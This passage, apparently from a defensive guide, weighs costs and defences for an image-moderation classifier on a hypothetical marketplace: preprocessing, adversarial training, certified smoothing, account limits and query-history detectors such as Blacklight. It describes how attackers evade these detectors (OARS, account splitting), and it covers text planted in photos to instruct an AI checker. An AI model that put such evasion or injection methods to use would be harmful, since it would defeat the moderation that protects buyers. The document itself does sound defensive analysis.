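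Their argument compares errors. Let a be the ordinary model's accuracy, s the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

z = s · a.

If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, then in 100,000 images it would make 4,950 errors on legitimate images and 1,000 on attacks. A robust model with 94.05 percent accuracy would make the same total of 5,950 errors, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse than the ordinary model. Any extra training cost makes the robust model even less attractive.

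The hypothetical marketplace receives 2,000 evasion attempts in a million photos, so s, the share of photos that are evasion attempts, is 0.2 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, a robust model could lose only 0.19 percentage points of accuracy before it caused more errors than it prevented.

Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their formula implies the opposite, because s · a rises with accuracy. This mistake doesn't affect the break-even point, but their assumption that attacks and ordinary errors cost the same does. They acknowledge that an error caused by an attacker can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one, such as when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it.

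To allow for this, suppose an ordinary error costs the marketplace $1.50 and a successful attack costs $15. Suppose also that the robust model is one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary model, and that attacks succeed on the ordinary model at the rates in the harm table.

| Monthly figures (all invented) | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 647 | 120 |
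| Cost of those attacks | $9,705 | $1,800 |
| Additional errors on honest photos | 0 | 9,980 |
| Cost of those errors | $0 | $14,970 |
| Total | $9,705 | $16,770 |

The robust model costs $7,065 more each month, not counting the cost of training it. If all 2,000 attacks succeeded, as Raff and colleagues assume, the ordinary model would cost $30,000 and the robust one would be cheaper. On these numbers, their conclusion holds because many attacks fail, which their calculation leaves out.

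They also make a practical argument. In the incidents they reviewed, they usually found that the attacker had an easier route or that a remedy existed outside machine learning. Even for the Chinese tax fraud with deepfaked faces, which they put at $77 million, they recommend fingerprints or in-person registration over a more robust face model. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also consider robust methods one of the few viable remedies for antivirus software, because an attacker can study the product at home.

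### When attackers adapt

The main objection is that success rates and costs change after the company calculates them. Debenedetti and colleagues more than halved the number of flagged queries by redesigning an attack. Image generators have made it cheap to produce a convincing photo of damage. A success rate can also jump. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026), six moderation services caught every explicit picture in a control test, then missed all of them in a newly devised kind of image file.

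Alecci and colleagues add that attacking takes less effort than defending. Attackers can apply simple edits automatically and in bulk, while the defender may need repeated checks, extra classifiers or human reviewers.

Raff and colleagues largely accept this objection. They expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will "eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector", and they want robustness on companies' long-term plans. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing, which for the marketplace depends on how often evasion attempts succeed against the ordinary model. The two models cost the same when that rate is 56 percent, and it is currently 32 percent. If half of the sellers who make ordinary edits obtained the specialist's software, the rate would rise to 61 percent, and the robust model would save $1,485 a month before training costs.

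That saving assumes that the robust model lets through only 6 percent of attacks. If it let through 20 percent, it would cost $2,715 a month more than the ordinary model, even after half the sellers had switched. Robustness against small pixel changes may do little against heavy edits. It would not have helped with the new image file, because there the services examined the wrong picture, and it would not reduce the refund losses.

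Severe harm could still justify the expense. At today's success rates, the robust model would reduce the expected number of serious injuries from 0.78 to 0.14 a year, for about $85,000 more. That is roughly $134,000 for each injury avoided, which many companies would pay if nothing cheaper achieved the same reduction.

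## Defences in image processing and in the model

Retraining the recognition model is one of the more expensive ways to defend against altered images. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but can still change how it processes each file before the model runs. The fair test of any defence is an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence and tries to defeat it.

### One picture for the model, the reviewer and the buyer

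Some attacks exploit differences between image programs, so that the model receives one picture and the buyer sees another from the same file. The marketplace can decode each upload once, apply any rotation, fill transparent areas with a fixed colour, keep a single frame and save the result as a new file. If the model, the reviewers and the buyers all get copies of that file, these attacks stop working. Conversion takes little computing, but sellers lose animation and transparency. An attacker who knows about the conversion has to fool the model with the converted picture.

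The image must still be shrunk for the model, so an attacker can still try to upload a picture that changes when shrunk. Averaging all the pixels in each block makes such pictures much harder to build. In the earlier example, the attacker had to darken only one pixel in a light block of 16. To lower the block's average from 210 to 40, the attacker would have to turn at least 13 of the 16 pixels black or nearly black, and a person would see a dark patch at full size too.

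Trail of Bits doubts that choosing a less vulnerable resizing method is a robust defence, because scaling attacks are not limited to the common methods. It recommends capping the dimensions of uploads and not shrinking them at all. This concern seems to apply less to plain averaging, where the attacker's difficulty comes from the arithmetic and not from a detail of the software. But a marketplace that averages a photo before sending it to a vendor should also make it small enough that the vendor barely needs to shrink it. The smaller photo loses detail. An object 45 pixels wide in a photo 1,600 pixels wide is only about 11 pixels wide once the photo is reduced to 400.

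Averaging is also slower than the vulnerable scaling methods, so a service that has to answer at once might prefer to check each file for signs of a scaling attack. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report that such checks reliably find attacks that replace the whole scaled-down image, even when the attacker adapts. They also report strong detection of attacks that change only a small part of the image, which would be enough for a seller to hide a knife.

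The marketplace can also show reviewers the full-size photo beside the exact copy that the model received. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) warns that the two can look completely different. A reviewer who saw a lamp in one and a weapon in the other could restore the honest listing. This takes a little more of the reviewer's time, and it doesn't help when the attacker's changes are invisible at both sizes.

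### Why recompression alone fails

Many websites recompress photos as JPEG files anyway, which can weaken attacks prepared on a substitute model or through queries. JPEG represents each small block of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The step size is usually larger for fine patterns, because people notice errors in those patterns less.

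Suppose the rounding step is 4 for a coarse pattern and 40 for a fine one, and both start at zero. If an attacker adds 12 to each, the change to the coarse pattern survives because 12 is a multiple of 4, but the change to the fine pattern is lost because 12 rounds to 0.

Early studies tested JPEG compression against attacks that were not designed to survive it. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small changes but could not undo larger ones, and concluded that it was not a safeguard by itself. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reported more promising preliminary results, finding that compression could greatly reduce the effect of attacks, especially in ensembles. However, *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found that standard JPEG did not stop newer attacks.

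*Feature Distillation* (2018) reports results against an attacker who knew about the compression and had full access to the model. At JPEG quality 75, the model classified none of the attacked pictures correctly. At quality 10, it classified 45 percent of them correctly, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 78 to 61 percent. Those 17 extra errors per hundred unaltered pictures would be far too many for a marketplace where only two pictures in a thousand are evasion attempts.

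Rounding during compression makes it harder for an attacker to work out how to change the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Attackers therefore calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, but still test the image after real compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses this method for a benign purpose, altering personal photos to prevent anyone from training a deepfake generator on them. The method shifts the changes into the coarser patterns that survive compression.

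Many other defences have had the same weakness. Athalye and colleagues, cited by Eykholt and colleagues, found that most proposed defences against evasion only hid the gradient, often without their designers realising it. Recompression is still worth keeping when a site already does it, since it weakens attacks by people who haven't allowed for it.

### Training on ordinary edits

The hypothetical marketplace loses far more to people who edit photos with apps than to specialists. If it owns its model, it can add edited photos with their correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to recognise, for example, a knife in a grainy photo.

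Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, tested training methods as a defence on the three simple tasks from the earlier DUMB study, such as telling cats from dogs. In one method, a fifth of the training pictures were edited, using noise, specks, blur, greyscale, inverted colours and black boxes. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by only 0.03 percent on average. This method gave modest but fairly consistent protection against weaker attacks and did poorly against stronger ones.

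A seller who knows about this training can pick an edit it left out. The researchers didn't include rotation, for example, which was popular with the advertisers on Tieba and Weibo. A company should therefore train on the edits it finds in its own rejected and reported uploads, and update that set as sellers change tactics.

### Checking several versions of one image

A company that rents its model can instead send it several versions of each photo and act on the highest score. This works best for reversible edits, such as the colour inversion that got many pictures past Amazon's service in the 2026 audit. Inverting those pictures again restores the originals, which the service had already flagged, so one extra request per upload would catch them. Greyscale is harder to reverse because it removes the colour information.

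Requests for one extra version of a million photos cost about $1,000 a month, but false alarms can cost more. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of honest photos in each of five versions, and the errors are unrelated, it flags 4.9 percent of honest photos in at least one version. That is about 39,000 more mistakes a month than with one version. At $1.50 each, the figure used in the previous section, they would cost $58,500, compared with an estimated $8,550 in harm from ordinary edits. The marketplace could reduce this cost by using one or two well-chosen versions and setting a higher threshold for them.

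An adaptive attacker has to find a picture that passes in every version. This is possible, since some images still fooled a research model after rotation, but each of them took millions of queries. Casual sellers are more likely to try another edit.

### Writing in the picture

A seller who photographs a flick knife beside a card reading "plastic stage prop" is trying to influence the model's judgement of the knife. The marketplace can use one program to find and transcribe the writing, then blur the words before another program judges the scene. The card then no longer affects the judgement of the knife, and the marketplace can check the words under its rules for text. Transcribing the words also lets OpenAI's moderation service check them for hate and harassment, which it looks for in text but not in images.

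The extra step takes computing time and can remove useful evidence, such as the "0.0%" on a bottle of alcohol-free beer. It can also miss a hateful meme whose words and picture are each harmless alone. A final check of the words and picture together would catch more of these memes, but would also let the seller's card influence the decision again. Attackers can also use writing that people can read but software usually can't, such as words hidden in generated landscapes.

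A different defence is needed when the photo includes a card that instructs the checker to approve the listing. The marketplace sets the task, and the checker should treat the photo only as evidence. If words in the photo can change the question, the seller gains some control over the system and has an interest in the result. The marketplace can limit this by asking a fixed question, accepting only a few possible answers, and leaving every action to ordinary software outside the model.

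Trail of Bits considers this kind of design the strongest defence against hidden instructions. It argues that text in an image should never start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. An automatic photo check has no user to confirm an action, so the marketplace has to build the limits into its software. Even with those limits, the card could cause a wrong verdict. Honest sellers have little reason to include text addressed to the checker in a photo, so the marketplace could send any listing with such text to a reviewer.

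### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training aims at small calculated changes. It fits the model to the most harmful change that the attacker could make to each training picture. With θ for the model's parameters, J for the loss and e for the perturbation budget, engineers look for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of J(θ, x + d, y) ].

The inner part finds the change d that makes the answer as wrong as possible within the budget. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of these worst cases, written E. Engineers can rarely find the true worst case, so they approximate it with the same gradient steps that an attacker would use.

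The two-pixel example shows why this can reduce accuracy. The violent picture has u = 120 and v = 60, and a second, harmless picture has both pixels at 60. An attacker with a budget of 16 may lower the violent picture's score or raise the harmless one's.

| Formula for the violence score | Violent picture | Harmless picture | Gap | Gap after the worst change to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.004u − 0.002v | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
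| 0.62 + 0.002u | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.056 |

The second formula separates the pictures slightly better under attack, so adversarial training would favour it. But it halves the gap between unaltered pictures, so ordinary variation between photos can more easily cause a mistake.

### When adversarial training pays

Marchiori and colleagues trained 240 classifiers in ten ways and ran more than 130,000 evaluations. They measured protection as the relative fall in the attack success rate, so a fall from 80 to 20 percent counts as 75 percent. "Adaptive" training, which strengthens the attacks as training proceeds and recalculates them against the current model, worked best. It often cut the success rates of the strongest attacks by more than 60 percent. Training helped most when the attacker's substitute model had the same architecture as the target.

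In 20.53 percent of assessments, however, the trained model was easier to attack than one without any defence. According to the published breakdown, the substitute and the target had different architectures in 81 percent of these failures. Two-thirds of the possible pairings had different architectures, so the failure rates differ less than the 81 percent suggests. If the pairings carried equal weight, training made the model easier to attack in roughly 25 percent of tests with different architectures and 11.5 percent with the same one.

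Most of these failures did little damage. Nearly three-quarters involved attacks that had succeeded on at most a fifth of pictures before the training. The average failure raised the attack's success rate by a relative 36 percent, for instance from 10 to 13.6 percent. A company worried about a strong attack can accept that risk more easily than one that mainly faces weak attacks.

The study is less informative about adaptive attackers. The researchers used a substitute model without adversarial training to prepare every calculated attack, even when the substitute otherwise matched the target. A specialist who trained a substitute in the same way as the defended model, or obtained the defended model itself, might do better.

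In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied a similar test to five detectors of faked faces. They trained the detectors on one collection of faces and attacked pictures from that collection or a new one. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Training | Familiar collection, same architecture | Familiar collection, different architecture | New collection, same architecture | New collection, different architecture |
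|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| One kind of attack, prepared on several models | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Three kinds of attack, prepared on several models | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The training worked very well on the familiar collection and hardly at all on the new one. But Serrano and colleagues counted every wrong answer after an attack as a success, including mistakes the detector might have made anyway. A detector that guessed would be wrong about 50 percent of the time, and the detectors were already much less accurate on the new collection, so the table can't show how much harm the attacks did there. Still, the results show that good performance on familiar pictures is a poor guide to how a defended identity check would handle a new kind of forgery.

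### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against attackers who use a public model as a substitute for the target. The defended model is trained on unaltered images and on adversarial images prepared using three or four public models. These adversarial images stay the same throughout training, whereas ordinary adversarial training has to recalculate its attacks as the model changes.

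The defence was tested against 264 transfer attacks, each pairing one of 24 public models with one of 11 attack methods. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, under whichever attack worked best.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best ordinary adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
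| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, whereas most methods in the study by Marchiori and colleagues hardly changed it. ImageNet is a much harder task than choosing between two labels, and Marchiori and colleagues left four-fifths of their training pictures unaltered. A company's own loss will probably depend on how hard its task is and what share of its training pictures it leaves unaltered.

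Training PubDef takes about half as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, 26 units against 50 in one example. The researchers prepared its training images with a single attack method, yet it held up fairly well against attack methods and models not used in its training. Using more public models in training raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about the same amount.

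PubDef protects only against the kind of attacker it was designed for. Someone with the model's parameters can reduce its accuracy to zero, and Sitawarin and colleagues expect that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute model. On a dataset of tiny images, an attack using 1,000 queries cut PubDef's accuracy from 96.1 to 8.8 percent. Adding a little random noise to every input raised accuracy under that attack to 75.6 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 92.6 percent. An attacker could average out some of the noise by repeating each query, but would need many more queries.

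In the marketplace example, transfer attacks caused only $75 of expected harm a month, so PubDef would be hard to justify there on routine costs. It would suit a company that keeps its model private, strictly limits queries and has much more to lose from each successful attack.

A company that builds its classifier on a public encoder could make the encoder robust. It would train a new encoder, g, to minimise the largest distance between g(x + d) and the original encoder's output, g₀(x), over all changes d within the budget. Since g still gives nearly the same numbers for unaltered pictures, the company may be able to keep the classifiers built on top. One training run would then serve several filters. If the new encoder is public, an attacker can still calculate attacks against it by the same method, but will need larger changes.

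### What a certified guarantee covers

Tests show only that particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee against every change up to a certain size, whatever method the attacker uses. The service makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. If the model would give that label to at least a share p of all such noisy copies, with p above one half, the smoothed answer cannot change while the attacker's change stays below

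R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is a straight-line distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels and the model gives the same label to all 1,000 copies of a photo. The service can then be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 99.3 percent, which makes R about 157 levels.

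A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening every value by one level moves the photo a distance of √150,528, or about 388 levels, which is outside the guarantee. A black sticker 50 pixels square on a light background moves it about 18,000 levels, more than 100 times the guaranteed distance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most of the edits that sellers use. The model may still answer correctly after such an edit, but nobody has proved that it will.

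The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same. If the filter misses a knife in the original photo, smoothing can certify that it will also miss the knife in slightly altered versions. Noise also causes some errors, particularly in a model trained only on clean pictures. At $1 per 1,000 requests, smoothing with 1,000 copies would cost $1 per photo, or $1 million a month for the marketplace. Smoothing makes more sense for a small number of valuable decisions where the attacker has to keep the changes tiny.

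### Which defence answers which attack

None of these defences stops the false refund photo, so the table leaves it out.

| Defence | Attack it answers | Main cost | What an adaptive attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode once and use one copy | Files that different programs show differently | No animation or transparency | Alter the converted picture |
| Average pixels when shrinking | Pictures that change when shrunk | Slower, and small objects lose detail | Make changes that people can see at full size |
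| Show reviewers the model's copy | A rival's picture that changes when shrunk | Reviewers' time | Use changes invisible at both sizes |
| Recompress | Finely patterned transfer and query attacks | Many ordinary errors at heavy settings | Put the changes in coarse patterns |
| Train on ordinary edits | Noise, blur and colour changes | Needs control of the model | Choose an edit missing from the training |
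| Check several versions | Edits that somebody can undo | More requests and false alarms | Find a picture that passes in every version |
| Read text separately | Banned words and misleading labels | Misses some meanings that depend on words and picture together | Write what software cannot read |
| Fix the task and limit the answers | Instructions hidden in images | Less automation | Still obtain a wrong verdict |
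| Adversarial training | Small calculated changes | Accuracy and computing | Make larger changes or use unfamiliar pictures |
| PubDef | Transfer from public models | About 2 points of accuracy on ImageNet | Train a private substitute or send queries |
| Robust encoder | Small changes aimed at a public encoder | Retraining the encoder | Make larger changes |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change within the certified distance | Perhaps 1,000 model runs per photo | Exceed the distance with a visible edit |

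## Defences around the model: accounts, limits, query records and human review

A company can make an attack unprofitable without changing its model, either by raising the cost of each attempt or by lowering what a success earns. A seller who loses 100 accounts at $5 each to list one $20 flick knife has lost money, even if the model eventually approves the photo. These measures also burden honest users, because the marketplace can't tell beforehand which sellers are honest.

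### Replies that reveal less

The hypothetical marketplace already hides the model's scores from sellers and tells them only whether it accepted a listing. Hiding scores protects a service less than it once did, because Liu and colleagues' 2026 label-only attack typically needs about 20 queries on commercial services.

Delayed replies slow such an attack, but if the marketplace announced its decisions once a day, honest sellers would lose up to a day's trade on each listing. It could delay only the photos that scored close to the threshold, though attackers could then infer from a delay that the score was close. Delaying a random selection of other listings as well would hide this.

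A service can also give suspicious users random answers or slightly false scores. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues) points out two drawbacks. An attacker may be able to tell from the pattern of replies which ones are random. A random answer can also approve a prohibited picture that nobody has altered, so an attacker might get a photo accepted just by uploading it twice.

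Uninformative replies hurt honest sellers most when they appeal. If the filter rejects a toy shop's photo of a plastic sword, and the shop learns only that the listing broke the rules, it can't tell whether the sword, the packaging or the wording was at fault. It therefore doesn't know what evidence to send. The marketplace could name the rule and the object without giving a score, but that still helps an attacker who has to lower the scores in several categories at once, because it reveals which one is still too high. An explanation is safer when it comes from a reviewer who judges the original photo without seeing the model's output, because it describes the picture and reveals nothing about the threshold.

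### Limits on uploads and penalties for violations

A limit of 100 photos a day per account would spread a 1,000-upload attack over ten days, or one day if the attacker had ten accounts. It would not slow an attack that needs only 20 uploads. An honest dealer listing 80 items from a house clearance, with six photos each, would need five days. A cap on how often a seller may replace the photo in a rejected listing would bother fewer people, but attackers could get round it by opening new listings.

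Penalties for flagged uploads have to allow for the filter's mistakes. Suppose an honest seller uploads 100 photos a month and the filter wrongly flags one photo in 1,000 at random. If the first flag closed an account, about 9.5 percent of such sellers would lose their accounts every month. If it took three flags in a month, only about 0.015 percent would. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, so someone who sells bread knives may get a flag on every listing. The marketplace should therefore count only flags that a reviewer has confirmed.

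The price of a new account matters more than the exact number of flags allowed per account. In the earlier example, a specialist's 1,000 trial uploads caused 420 flags. If the service closed each account at its third flag, the specialist would lose 140 accounts. Those accounts would cost $700 at $5 each, but less than $17 at 12 cents each, the price the Cambridge researchers found for an Amazon account's phone check.

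*ADAGE* (2025), a study of model theft, describes two general ways to make accounts harder to obtain. A trusted outside company can verify each user's identity, or the service can require users to solve a computing puzzle. Identity checks exclude some honest people who lack documents and create a store of personal data that could leak. Puzzles are a weak deterrent here. If each upload required ten seconds of computing, one computer could complete 1,000 uploads in less than three hours, while sellers with old phones would have to wait at every upload.

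A refundable deposit of $20 would raise the specialist's loss on 140 accounts by $2,800. But some honest sellers can't spare $20, and every mistaken ban would take money from an honest seller. Deposits also fail against attackers who take over existing accounts, as the advertisers on Tieba did, because the ban then falls on the account's real owner.

### Comparing each upload with earlier ones

Query-history detection looks for the series of near-identical images that query attacks produce. Research papers call it stateful detection. It works in four steps.

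1. The service computes a fingerprint of the new upload.
2. It searches its stored fingerprints for close matches.
3. If it finds enough of them, it rejects the upload, closes the account or alerts a reviewer.
4. It stores the new fingerprint and deletes old ones after a set time.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the original query-record defence against adversarial images. They trained a neural network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The service keeps a separate record for each account and measures the average distance between a new upload and the 50 closest earlier ones. If that average is too small, the service closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further uploads. The delay makes it harder for attackers, and for wrongly banned users, to learn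 which upload triggered the closure.

Chen and colleagues set the limit so that it would flag 0.1 percent of ordinary images, and tested the method on photos of 32 by 32 pixels. Two unmodified attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered an average of 288 detections per successful image and the other 6,377. If the service closes an account after each detection, the attacker needs about that many accounts. The researchers then tried to defeat their own method by disguising every upload. Their best disguise succeeded on 76 percent of images and reduced the detections to 97.

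An attacker with only one account could instead wait for the service to delete its records before each detection. If the service kept them for 100 hours, waiting 97 times would take more than a year. But the detection method can't flag an account until it has 50 earlier uploads to compare, so an attacker can make about 50 uploads per account without being flagged. The 2026 attack needs only about 20 uploads, so it could finish before then.

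### Blacklight's shared record

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers can get as many accounts as they like. Its defence therefore keeps one query record for all accounts and rejects suspicious uploads instead of banning users.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely. With steps of 50, the values 112, 63 and 205 become 2, 1 and 4. If an attacker raises each value by 3, the rounded values stay the same. Blacklight then takes every overlapping run of, for example, 20 rounded values and converts it into a code, using a secret number so that attackers can't predict the result. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,053 such runs, and changing one value affects at most 20 of them. Blacklight keeps 50 of the codes as the picture's fingerprint and flags an upload if more than 25 match those of any earlier picture.

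Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four collections of images. It detected every attack. On average, it detected four of them within seven uploads and the fifth, the Boundary Attack, within 19 to 48. It flagged 61.6 to 100 percent of the uploads in each test, and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary images. When it rejected the flagged uploads, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts.

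On the small photos, Chen and colleagues' method flagged under 2 percent of the attack uploads because it cleared its query record after each detection. Attackers who simply switched accounts succeeded on 78 to 100 percent of images. This comparison treats accounts as free, so it understates the older method's value on a site where accounts are expensive.

Blacklight also has to clear its record periodically. If it did so daily, an attacker who stopped at every rejection and resumed after the next clearance would have needed about three years with the fastest of the five attacks. An attack that needs 21 uploads would take only about three weeks, even at one upload a day. Liu and colleagues report that a randomised version of their attack gets past Blacklight without waiting for the record to be cleared, whereas Blacklight caught the competing attacks at least 95 percent of the time.

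Either system can flag honest sellers as attackers when they upload near-identical pictures. A seller might brighten a rejected photo and try again, or two shops might use the same supplier's photo. Blacklight's low false alarm rate was measured on standard test collections, which probably contain far fewer such duplicates than a marketplace does.

### How OARS defeated the detectors

An attacker can infer from every rejection that two uploads were too similar. In 2023, Feng and colleagues used this in a method called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). It uses the rejections to estimate how different successive uploads have to be, then adjusts an existing query attack to keep them that far apart. The table shows results against the Blacklight defence on 100 ordinary-sized photos. Without OARS, Blacklight stopped all six attacks completely.

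| Attack | Reply the attacker saw | Wrong label sought | Success with OARS | Average uploads when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | A chosen one | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | Any | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Label only | Any | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | A chosen one | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label only | A chosen one | 50% | 37,924 |
| Boundary | Label only | Any | 38% | 4,262 |

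The defence still raised the attacker's costs, but only slightly, with Feng and colleagues estimating less than $1 to about $18 per image for the additional queries. Those are vendor prices, and on a marketplace the rejected queries could also lead to penalties. But if the service closes accounts and keeps a separate query record for each, the attacker does not need OARS. Against the method by Chen and colleagues, ordinary attacks succeeded on at least 98 percent of small photos with an average of 2 to 21 accounts. The original study reported much higher counts for NES and the Boundary Attack because its tests were harder. Both attacks received only labels and had to produce a specific wrong one, whereas Feng and colleagues gave NES the scores and accepted any wrong label from the Boundary Attack. They also tested two newer attacks, Square and SurFree, which needed only 2 and 3 accounts.

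Making the Blacklight detector stricter, by lowering the similarity it needed for a match, raised false alarms from 0.2 to 0.9 percent, yet every attack still succeeded on more than 63 percent of images. Combining Blacklight with another detector, PIHA, left attack success rates between 63 and 95 percent.

### What defenders have tried since

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), by the same six researchers as OARS, derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links related uploads into a graph and uses the shape of the whole graph to detect attacks, rather than relying only on the similarity of two pictures. It reports more robust results than Blacklight and PIHA, including against two strategies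 for evading detection.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) added a check on the model's scores. In a query attack, each upload depends on earlier replies, so the scores tend to drift. A steady fall such as 0.86, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.79 is more suspicious than a fluctuation such as 0.85, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.86. The system first collects similar uploads, with some secret randomness in the comparison, then tests whether their scores are related over time.

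The new system is better than Blacklight at distinguishing attacks from harmless pictures that resemble one another. In two tests, Blacklight wrongly flagged 100 and 96 of 100 harmless series of camera stills. A version tuned to avoid these mistakes flagged none of them, but caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attacks. The new system caught all the attacks and flagged none of the harmless series. The study did not test cases such as a seller gradually brightening a rejected photo, which could still produce a drifting score.

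Lee and colleagues also report that OARS never succeeded against their system within 50,000 queries. They tried two OARS attacks on 20 images from each of two collections, and tested only the similarity check. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 14 percent. Their version of OARS may also have been weak, since on the small photos it never succeeded against Blacklight, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported 82 and 98 percent success with the same two attacks. The new system may well be an improvement, but this test is poor evidence that it withstands OARS.

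The system can also detect an attack too late. The score test needs at least 15 similar uploads, and on ordinary-sized photos the system took 45 on average to identify an attack. An attacker who needs only 21 uploads would usually have finished by then.

### Many accounts and practice elsewhere

Splitting an attack among accounts defeats any rule that examines each account alone. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies this problem in chat services, where a group of accounts tries to copy a model. Each account sends as many queries as a typical honest user, so only a comparison across accounts could reveal the group. In the study's tests, 50 colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of those observed. They would be much harder to detect among 100,000 accounts, where they would make up 0.05 percent.

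Account limits work better against copying than against evasion. *D-ADD* (2025) examines at most 64 recent queries from each account. A copying method that needs 6 million queries would have to spread them over thousands of accounts to avoid detection, but a 21-query evasion attack fits inside one account's record. A record shared by all accounts, like Blacklight's, is more useful against evasion because an attack's uploads resemble one another even when they come from different accounts.

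The marketplace's records don't help if the attacker practises on the vendor's public service and uploads only the finished picture to the marketplace. The vendor could look for signs of practice, but its honest customers also send many near-identical prohibited pictures, because their own users upload them. The vendor could also require proof that a customer runs a real business, or offer the marketplace a retrained version that nobody else can buy, so that fewer pictures developed on the public service work there.

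Restricting access can harm small businesses that rely on cheap services, and it can also harm the public by making independent audits harder. Alecci and colleagues could send 600,000 queries in their 2026 audit because vendors let outsiders use their models. If vendors admit only approved customers, they should make an exception for independent researchers.

An attacker who practises on a local model sends no queries for a service to record. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest combining their method with adversarial training to defend against transfer attacks. In their test, the training reduced the error rate under a simple transfer attack from 73.8 to 14.4 percent. It also raised the error rate on unaltered photos from 7.8 to 14.6 percent, which many honest sellers would notice.

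### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 1,000 belong to attacks. The detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It raises 900 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 8 percent of its alerts are real.

In general, if s is the share of uploads that belong to attacks, t the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

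share of alerts that are real = s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f).

Throughout the table, s is 0.01 percent and t is 90 percent. Feng and colleagues measured the false alarm rates for Blacklight, which were 0.2 percent at its normal settings and 0.9 percent at its stricter ones.

| False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
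| 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 0.2% | 900 | 19,998 | 4% |
| 0.9% | 900 | 89,991 | 1% |

Catching every attack would add only 100 true alerts, which would barely change these shares. Reducing false alarms matters much more. If a further check kept 90 percent of the true alerts and only 5 percent of the false ones, the 0.1 percent row would have 810 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so 62 percent would be real. This assumes that the two checks don't make the same mistakes.

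The system by Lee and colleagues has an average false positive rate of 6 percent on ordinary-sized photos in mixed streams of uploads. They define this rate in one place as the share of harmless uploads that the system flags, and in another as the share of flagged uploads that are harmless. Under the first definition, a service with 10 million uploads a day would get about 600,000 false alerts a day. Under the second, the rate depends on how common attacks were in the test, so it doesn't apply to a service where attacks are much rarer. More than a quarter of the harmless images were camera stills, which makes the test harder than some real streams. A company considering such a system should test it on its own uploads before using it to impose any penalty.

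Grouping alerts can also help. If the 1,000 attack uploads consist of 20 series of 50, a reviewer can judge each series as a whole, and a single false alarm about an unrelated photo will draw less attention. But if the uploads are one edited photo from each of 1,000 casual sellers, query-history detection will miss nearly all of them because there is no series to find.

### Turning the defences against honest users

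If the service closed an account after every alert, most of the people affected would be honest users. At the rates above, up to 9,999 of them would lose their accounts each day. A rival could also trigger alerts deliberately, for example by preparing a stock photo that causes a false alarm, and every shop that used the photo would lose its account.

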